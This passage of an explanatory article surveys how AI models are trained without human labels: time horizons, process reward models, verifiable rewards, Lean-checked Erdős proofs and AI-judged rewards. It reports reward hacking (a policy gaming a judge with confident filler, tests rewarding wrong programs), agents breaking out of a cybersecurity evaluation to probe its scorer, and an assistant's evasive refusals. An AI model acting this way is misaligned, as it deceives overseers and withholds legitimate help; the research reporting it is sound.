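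As an attempted remedy, Khanal and colleagues gave the agents a notepad for recording what they had found, but on long tasks it lowered the scores or made no real difference for each of the ten models. Remembering more of what has happened doesn't help much if the agent can't tell which parts were mistakes.

### A few hard steps can stop a model

Khanal and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail service tasks on one attempt but succeeded on all eight attempts at only 25% of them. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of tasks. It must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others.

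Steps within a task can differ in the same way. Pushkin and Abbé (*LEAD*, 2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for every move. To keep early mistakes from affecting later moves, they made a separate request for each move and showed the model only the current position.

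Isolating the moves usually helped, but it also kept the model from revisiting an earlier error. Most moves had almost no errors, but OpenAI's o4-mini got certain hard moves wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. Majority voting makes errors on such a move more likely, just as extra labels do when labellers share a bias. If a model is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 101 attempts will be wrong about 98% of the time.

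Pushkin and Abbé therefore let the model look ahead. When several attempts at a move disagreed, the model worked out the next eight moves from the current position and the previous one. They accepted the move that clearly won a vote among these longer attempts. A bad move sometimes led to a contradiction a few moves later, which gave the model a chance to revise it. With n at 13, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs this way and in none when it voted on isolated moves. GPT-5.2 solved the version with 17 pieces a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

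Nobody labelled the hard moves for the models. The extra information came from the puzzle itself, where the consequences of a bad move soon become visible. The hard moves also differed from one model to another, so human labels for one model's weak points might be of limited use for another. Few real tasks give such clear feedback, though, and these models had the full strategy from the start.

### How long a task can models complete?

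LeCun's formula can also be turned round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Sinha and colleagues write it as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where s is the required chance of success, p is the accuracy of each step and H is the number of steps. At a 50% chance of success, a model with 99% accuracy per step can manage about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can manage about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the possible task ten times as long. A test of short questions would barely register the difference.

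METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long the work takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

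If failures arrived at a constant rate, GPT-4's horizon would mean an 18% chance of failure for each minute of human work, and GPT-5's about 0.3%. A fall this large in two and a half years makes the formula a weak argument for a fixed ceiling, though LeCun acknowledged that training could reduce e. METR counts only whether the model completed the task, so its measurements can't show whether models make fewer mistakes or repair more of them.

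The longest time horizons have become harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for many uses. If the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks lasting about five hours and 99% of tasks lasting about 14 minutes.

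### Do people have to label the steps?

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can show where a solution went wrong. OpenAI trained one on human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked about 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, as good, bad or neutral. The researchers had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the process reward model to choose one. It chose a correct solution to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

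Step labels clearly helped there. They also catch solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer misses. But the experiment used the labels to choose among finished solutions and did not train the policy with reinforcement learning, so it left open whether the advantage would persist under such training.

Developers soon found ways to get step labels without people. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the known answer. If seven of eight attempts succeed after step 4 but only one of eight after step 5, step 5 probably contains a mistake.

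This method measures the model's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step may get a good label because a capable model repairs it and still reaches the answer, while a correct step in a very hard problem may get a bad label because the model can't finish. The labels also depend on which model finishes the solutions, so they can become outdated as it improves.

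Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Labels made by having a model finish the solution produced worse process reward models than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The team then kept only the solutions where the finishing method and the judge agreed on the location of the error. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these labels scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. A model of the same size trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5. This shows that a developer could get a better process reward model without paying people to label the steps. It doesn't show that each machine label was better, because the two training sets differed in size and in the solutions they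 contained. The test itself still relied on human experts, who marked the errors in ProcessBench.

Reward models may even be able to learn about steps from labels on whole answers. An ordinary reward model gives a meaningful score only at the end of an answer. Halfway through, its scores are little better than chance at predicting which of two answers people will prefer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to predict the final score at every token, using the same preference labels. For the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss at the end. In one example, when a model listing Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply, then partly recovered as later numbers were correct.

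For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter version on mathematics solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. It scored 44.9, the best result among the compared methods that used only such labels. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter process reward model, trained on step labels, scored 78.3. Some of that gap must come from size, but Qwen's much smaller model still scored 73.5. So step labels add a good deal to what a reward model can learn from final answers, even when a language model supplies the step labels.

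Process reward models have faults of their own, whoever labels the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek's developers did not rely on one for training. They found it hard to define a step outside tidy mathematical problems and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also found that a policy would exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. Rewarding every step gives the policy more chances to earn undeserved reward, so better labels don't remove the danger of overoptimization.

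### Learning to correct mistakes from results alone

Training can also reward only the result, so that the policy learns by trial and error which steps lead to it. Suppose a policy gets 60% of problems right when it writes straight through to an answer. In the few attempts where it rechecks its work, it fixes half of its mistakes and gets 80% right. Attempts with a recheck earn a higher average reward, so training makes rechecking more common, even though nobody has labelled any steps or told the policy to recheck.

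DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in roughly this way, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found signs of self-correction in the pretrained model DeepSeek started from. Reinforcement learning may therefore not have created this habit from nothing, but may have made an occasional behaviour more common, as in the example above.

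*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) measured correction more directly. The researchers had a model answer each mathematics problem and then try to improve its answer without being told whether it was right. At first, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, with rewards that depended on correct answers, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

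Training the model to copy successful corrections had worked much less well, partly because the mistakes in the examples differed from those the trained model went on to make. DAgger was designed to solve this problem. Reinforcement learning solved it without an expert, because the model practised correcting its own mistakes and its corrections could be checked against known answers.

These results contradict the forum participant's claim that people would have to write corrections on the scale of the internet, at least for problems with known answers. Step labels can still make training on long tasks faster. A single reward at the end of a 1,000-step task gives the policy very little information about which step to change, and a policy that never succeeds gets no useful signal. Judges or repeated attempts can supply many of the step labels.

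## How far do automatic checks replace human labels?

A program can score a model's output by comparing an answer with a known result or by running code against a set of tests. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For some tasks, these rewards come close to what Karpathy wanted, a reward as hard to game as winning at Go.

Automatic checks avoid one of the main weaknesses of reward models, which become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the right answer is 42, it stays right however strange the working that led to it. Preference labels lose value as the policy changes, but a reference answer that a person writes once can be used to reward every future attempt at that problem.

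### How training on checked answers works

The best-known public account comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method called group relative policy optimization, which repeats the same cycle thousands of times:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each answer. In the simplest case, an answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
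3. The program compares each reward with the group's average to get the answer's advantage.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

The advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers and only one passes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

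| Answer | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely, even if the first contains clumsy steps and the others contain good ones. Over many groups, the probability rises most for steps that usually lead to correct answers.

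If three of the four answers had passed, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions that the policy sometimes gets right, and must replace them as the policy improves.

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty but made it very weak, with β at 0.001. Under the exact solution from the first section, a β that small would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty sets almost no limit on how far the policy can move. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, which the penalty compares the policy against, with the latest policy.

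In practice, automatic checks can improve a policy only if it sometimes writes a correct answer. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, about one group in 62,500 contains a success.

### Where DeepSeek still used preferences

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model that learned to recheck its own work, by having a program check its answers. The training started from a pretrained model and used no example answers or preference labels. It ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, so the program checked about 5.3 million answers.

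Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to a later version of the paper (the first version reported 71.0%). Voting among several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both results were well above the average for human competitors.

However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-domain questions. To address these problems, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, first on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then using automatic checks and a reward for keeping to one language. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, which combined the best of its own answers with material on other subjects.

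The last round of reinforcement learning used automatic checks for reasoning and two reward models for general requests. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs judged by a language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

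DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps because it found that longer training could lead the policy to exploit them. R1 used no human preference labels for reasoning and largely replaced them with AI feedback for helpfulness.

### Does this training add ability?

R1-Zero's test scores could have risen because it learned to solve new problems, or because it became more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these explanations with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

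pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the starting model on a single attempt, but the starting model can solve more of the test given enough attempts.

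In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

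Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since a model may guess the right number in hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest questions they had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model had given at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The starting model also already assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely but added no new kinds of reasoning and lost some solutions. Training a model on answers from a stronger one, by contrast, did extend what it could solve.

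This design shows what a model can do within a practical number of attempts. It gives little evidence about solutions that the starting model would find once in a million attempts, and the total can fall even when there are new successes. Some training runs were also short. One coding model trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass through the training data. The trained model could solve a non-trivial fraction of them, including some from a test unlike its training questions. But as training went on, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on the hardest questions, those with no correct answer in eight attempts, raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the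 starting model's level.

Tracking individual problems can reveal gains that don't show in the overall score, but some of them may be due to chance. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so it would solve some of the "unsolvable" problems if given another 256 attempts without any training. The improvement over the starting model's overall score is stronger evidence, since chance is as likely to help one model as the other.

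*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that protects a model's ability to solve problems it solved only occasionally before training. The method also improved accuracy on a single attempt, and most of its advantage came from keeping those problems solvable. This suggests that some of the narrowing Yue and colleagues saw came from training choices that developers can change.

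Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, in which models learned to do this through RLVR. Learning to combine two operations is useful, but these experiments don't show that the model could have learned either operation from scratch. The same paper cites theoretical work suggesting that in many cases the starting model must already have a reasonable probability of giving good answers.

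*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so even with 256 attempts it would have only a 0.02% chance of solving it at least once. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the long problem on 12% of single attempts. The model could already do each step, but training lets it solve a problem that it couldn't solve in practice before.

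RLVR seems mainly to make existing ability more reliable on short problems, but on long ones that reliability can amount to a new ability. Neither side's evidence implies that further improvement requires human preference labels. If Yue and colleagues are right, developers would need a better pretrained model, a stronger teacher or better exploration.

### Proofs of problems that nobody had solved

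Mathematicians can give a model problems with no known solution, which tests more directly whether its output goes beyond existing text. They can check some solutions automatically using Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Once a person has written the problem in Lean, a program can check whether each step of a submitted proof follows.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. A model has to write a complete Lean proof that a conjecture is true or false.

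Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but proved each of two others in only one of three attempts. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

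By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a much larger release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of the problems it was given.

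About 42% of the main results in these manuscripts had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes one such error, a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

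The verified proofs show that a model can produce correct work that nobody had written before, including work that leading specialists had failed to produce. This is strong evidence that models aren't limited to the level of existing text. The ideas may not all have been new, however. Scientific American reported that two of ten results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and Epoch AI gave the models it tested an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

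These results are much weaker evidence of how the models learned. OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra or the model behind the October manuscripts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their ability came from automatic checks, human labels or other sources. Verifying a finished proof in Lean does not show that Lean supplied the reward during training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. Sutherland advised treating as unverified the claim that a single agent solved the problems from a single prompt until other people can use the model.

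### What people still have to supply

An automatic check is only as good as the problem and the test behind it. Suppose someone translates a conjecture about positive whole numbers into Lean but accidentally includes zero, for which it is false. A model could "disprove" the conjecture using zero, and Lean would accept the proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that for OpenAI's August results, a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

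For the Erdős test, 50 of the 68 Lean statements came from an existing collection. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. To prevent cheating, the checking program ran in a separate container and confirmed that each proof addressed exactly the original statement. Reviewing statements is far less work than judging every proof, but a mistake in a statement would affect every model that attempted it.

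Writing a proof in Lean can also be a large project. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Without a formal version, people must read the argument to check it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

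Most developers use simple checks, which can accept wrong answers. On hard problems, even a test with a small error rate can reward mostly wrong answers. Suppose a test passes every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If the model writes a correct program half the time, about 5% of the rewarded programs are wrong. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, about 83% are wrong, and training would mostly reinforce whatever lets incorrect programs pass. Wen, Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and the trained model's mistakes became harder for people to find.

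Automatic checks can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, runs tests on models' fixes to problems in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If a developer used such tests for training, a correct program could receive a negative advantage because it failed the tests while another program happened to pass.

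A capable policy may also look for weaknesses in the scoring. METR reported in August 2026 that agents that had broken out of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in how its scorer worked.

A reward supplied by a program is still a proxy, and it can differ from what people want. Developers can often fix a bad test more easily than a reward model, because they can read the test and see why an answer passed, but someone still has to notice the problem.

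RLVR also needs a steady supply of suitable problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. Open problems have no reference answers, so a developer who wanted to train on them would need a proof checker or some other judge. Some developers reward answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts, a method discussed in a later section.

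### Does the improvement carry over to work without a check?

No program can check whether a eulogy is moving or a manager's advice is wise. Developers would need fewer preference labels for such tasks if training on mathematics also made models better at them, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

R1-Zero is a fairly clean test of automatic checks, because its rewards covered only correctness and format. DeepSeek reported strong results in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, but those questions have definite answers too. In writing and open-domain questions, the model's performance was limited, and DeepSeek added other data and reward models to improve it. The automatic checks did not make even R1-Zero's mathematics easy to read. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in the right language, readability improved but accuracy fell slightly, a trade that rewarding only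 correct answers would not encourage.

There is better evidence that training on checkable tasks first helps later training on human preferences. ByteDance's researchers got better results in RLHF when they began with mathematics and coding, although they changed the choice of prompts at the same time. According to the 2024 survey, R1's preference rewards were workable only because earlier stages had already made its reasoning robust. In both cases, developers still used a reward model for general requests.

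Long written proofs fall between sums and essays, since they are either valid or not but have no short answer for a program to compare. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs in ordinary language, which former medallists graded. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* notes that the model was general-purpose, unlike earlier systems built specifically for mathematics. Its success could mean that skill at checkable problems carries over to proofs, or that OpenAI had found a way to reward proofs directly. OpenAI did not share enough technical detail to tell which.

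The October manuscripts suggest that correctness and good writing can improve separately. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. A checker could in principle verify all 30, but it could not have identified which ones were relevant.

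## How good are reward models built by other models?

A language model can judge things no program can check, such as a eulogy or a manager's advice, and it costs far less than a person. Its judgements are useful for training if they produce a policy about as good as one trained on human judgements, or if the money saved buys enough extra feedback to make up the difference in quality.

Developers get rewards from other models in four main ways.

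| Method | Where the reward comes from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI preference labels | A model compares pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from its choices | Prompts, instructions or principles, and sometimes labels for part of the task |
| Direct judging | A model scores or compares the policy's answers during training | Prompts and a question for the judge |
| Rubric scoring | A model checks each answer against written criteria | The criteria and their weights, unless a model writes them |
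| Token probabilities | A model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer | Prompts and a choice of model |

People have also shaped the judge, because it was trained on text they wrote. Most judges were then trained further on example answers or preference labels.

### Principles in place of labels

The first test of AI feedback came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to fix a fault in an earlier assistant, which often dodged sensitive questions with replies such as "I can't answer that". It had learned this from crowdworkers, who rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmless behaviour and had language models apply them in five steps:

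1. An assistant already trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. When a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers show the assistant a randomly chosen principle and ask it to criticise its answer, then rewrite it. They do this four times for each prompt.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
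4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another language model says which better fits a randomly chosen principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model against it.

One principle is a question about which answer is less harmful, with a suggestion to imagine what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The labelling model assigns a probability to each answer. If it gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, the reward model learns to predict 70% for A, which worked much better than simply labelling A as the better answer.

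When the labelling model reasoned in writing before giving a preference, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers moved them into the range from 40% to 60%, because policies otherwise learned to give more extreme answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.4.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and it lost little helpfulness. But the test favoured the AI labels. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked only which answer was more harmless, which probably encouraged evasive choices. In the final test, it told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections. The result is therefore weaker evidence about who judges better than about how easily each kind of label can be changed. Anthropic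 could update the AI labels by rewriting a principle, but it would have had to collect the human labels again.

Overoptimization appeared here too, as policies trained for too long became harsh or included stock phrases in most answers to harmful prompts, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading examples.

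Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. Its reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the assistant that rewrote its own answers had already been trained with human feedback (RLHF).

### AI labels against human labels

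*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared reward models trained on human and AI labels, which Constitutional AI had not done. The Google researchers took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 Large label them again. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, because language models often favour an answer for its position. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People evaluated the resulting policies.

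| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences on summaries and helpful replies could easily be due to chance. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Both policies scored above the starting model's 64% on harmlessness, and the advantage of AI labels there was too large to attribute to chance.

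PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful replies and 72% of harmless ones. The figure for summaries is slightly above the 73% to 77% agreement between people that an earlier study found on similar pairs, but Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are probably easier.

For harmlessness, agreement with existing human labels was a poor guide to how useful the AI labels would be. The AI labeller disagreed with more than a quarter of the human labels, yet people found the policy trained on its labels more harmless than the one trained on human labels. The AI labeller may have applied one standard more consistently than a crowd of workers, or its standard may have been closer to that of the final evaluators.

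The labeller didn't have to be much larger than the policy. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, but people still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. That was not significantly worse than the 71% achieved with the large labeller. Reward models tolerate many randomly reversed human labels, and the small model's mistakes may have been similarly random.

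These results are good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for ordinary summaries and conversation. The labelling model had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning, so its labels did not need an earlier round of RLHF to match human ones. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. But people can judge a short summary in a minute or two, and the policy was small even for 2023, so the experiment does not show whether AI labels would improve a strong policy any further than human ones.

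Combining human and model labels did no better than using human labels alone, although Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might work. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people instead verified a set of labels, which language models used as a guide to curate a much larger set.

### Asking a judge during training

A reward model fitted to AI labels goes out of date as the policy changes, just like one fitted to human labels. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the reward model and had PaLM 2 Extra-Small score every answer during training, on a scale from 1 to 10. They took the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each:

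score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the judge assigns a 20% probability to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the answer gets a reward of 7.1. Two answers that would both have earned a 7 can therefore get slightly different rewards, so training can push the policy towards the one with the higher reward.

Lee and colleagues trained a summarization model directly on a judge model's feedback, without a separate reward model. People preferred its summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model first. In head-to-head comparisons of the two methods, people chose the directly judged model's summaries 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that fitting a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and that direct judging also avoids the problem of the reward model becoming outdated.

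Distribution shift can still occur with direct judging. The judge does not rely on a fixed set of labelled pairs, but the policy can still produce answers unlike anything in the judge's own training data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy long enough to test the effect of such a shift. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model school mathematics problems and had a judge read each solution and answer "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". In the main experiment the policy judged its own answers, though a fixed copy of the starting model worked about as well as the judge.

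Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a run that used the known answers. Some of the rise may have come from the policy learning the required format, because a program counted only answers it could find in a box at the end of the solution. Even so, the reward from the question was nearly as useful to the policy as the reward from the answer key.

With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The judge tended to agree with confident claims, so the policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write sentences such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

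Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that most of them rewarded. Showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of the prompts largely prevented it, and 10% kept accuracy stable. For a set of 7,500 problems, 1% would be 75 known answers. Rentschler and Roberts think these cases anchor the judge's standard of correctness. They tested this only on school mathematics, where a trusted answer is a single number, and it is less clear what a developer would show a model that judges eulogies.

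### Scoring against a written rubric

A judge that is asked "Is this a good answer?" has to decide what good means. A rubric splits that decision into separate criteria. If a user asks about chest pain, the rubric might give three points for advising them to call an ambulance, two for listing the warning signs and one for plain language. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total points.

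The weights matter as much as the criteria. Rentschler and Roberts used several questions at once to train for both accuracy and brevity, with the reward

r = w₁ · log p₁ + w₂ · log p₂ + …

where each p is the probability the judge gives to the desired reply and each w is a weight chosen by the developer. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity 0.5. A long answer with a 90% probability of "correct" and 40% of "concise" earns −0.56. A short answer with 60% and 90% earns exactly the same. The developer may not have meant to treat those answers as equally good, and nothing in the training would reveal it.

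A developer can see why an answer scored well by reading the rubric, just as they can read a program's tests. But a policy can satisfy the wording of the criteria and still write a poor answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, rubric rewards led to overoptimization on the medical task.

A constitution is a rubric that applies to every prompt, so 16 principles can serve for hundreds of thousands of comparisons. The ambulance criterion applies only to questions like the one about chest pain, so other prompts need new criteria. DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that DeepSeek released in 2025, writes its own principles for each prompt, criticises the answers against them, and combines the scores from several attempts. Combining attempts reduces accidental errors, but it can't add a criterion that is missing from all of them. People contributed indirectly to these principles, because DeepSeek used existing preference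 labels to train the judge.

### Rewarding answers that another model expected

A model can also provide a reward without giving a verdict. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) used a second model, the verifier, to calculate the probability of every token in each answer. The reward is the average logarithm of those probabilities, so an answer scores well if the verifier might have generated it too. In their example, a thoughtful answer averaged −0.6 per token, equivalent to a typical probability of 55%, while an empty answer averaged −3.4, or about 3%.

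In one experiment, a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters served as the verifier for training policies with 0.5 to 1.5 billion. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, whose preference labels were discarded. Two language models judged the results on 805 test prompts. In all six cases, the trained policies beat the versions they started from, winning between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons. Policies that had already learned to follow instructions improved the least.

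Gorbett and Shirazi's method did slightly worse than DPO in their tests, though they write that it matches DPO. Their policy won 44.0% of direct comparisons with a DPO model trained from the same starting model. With 805 prompts, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Against a common reference, the starting model won 31.0% of comparisons, their policy 36.2% and the DPO model 37.6%. The method therefore gave much of DPO's benefit without any preference labels.

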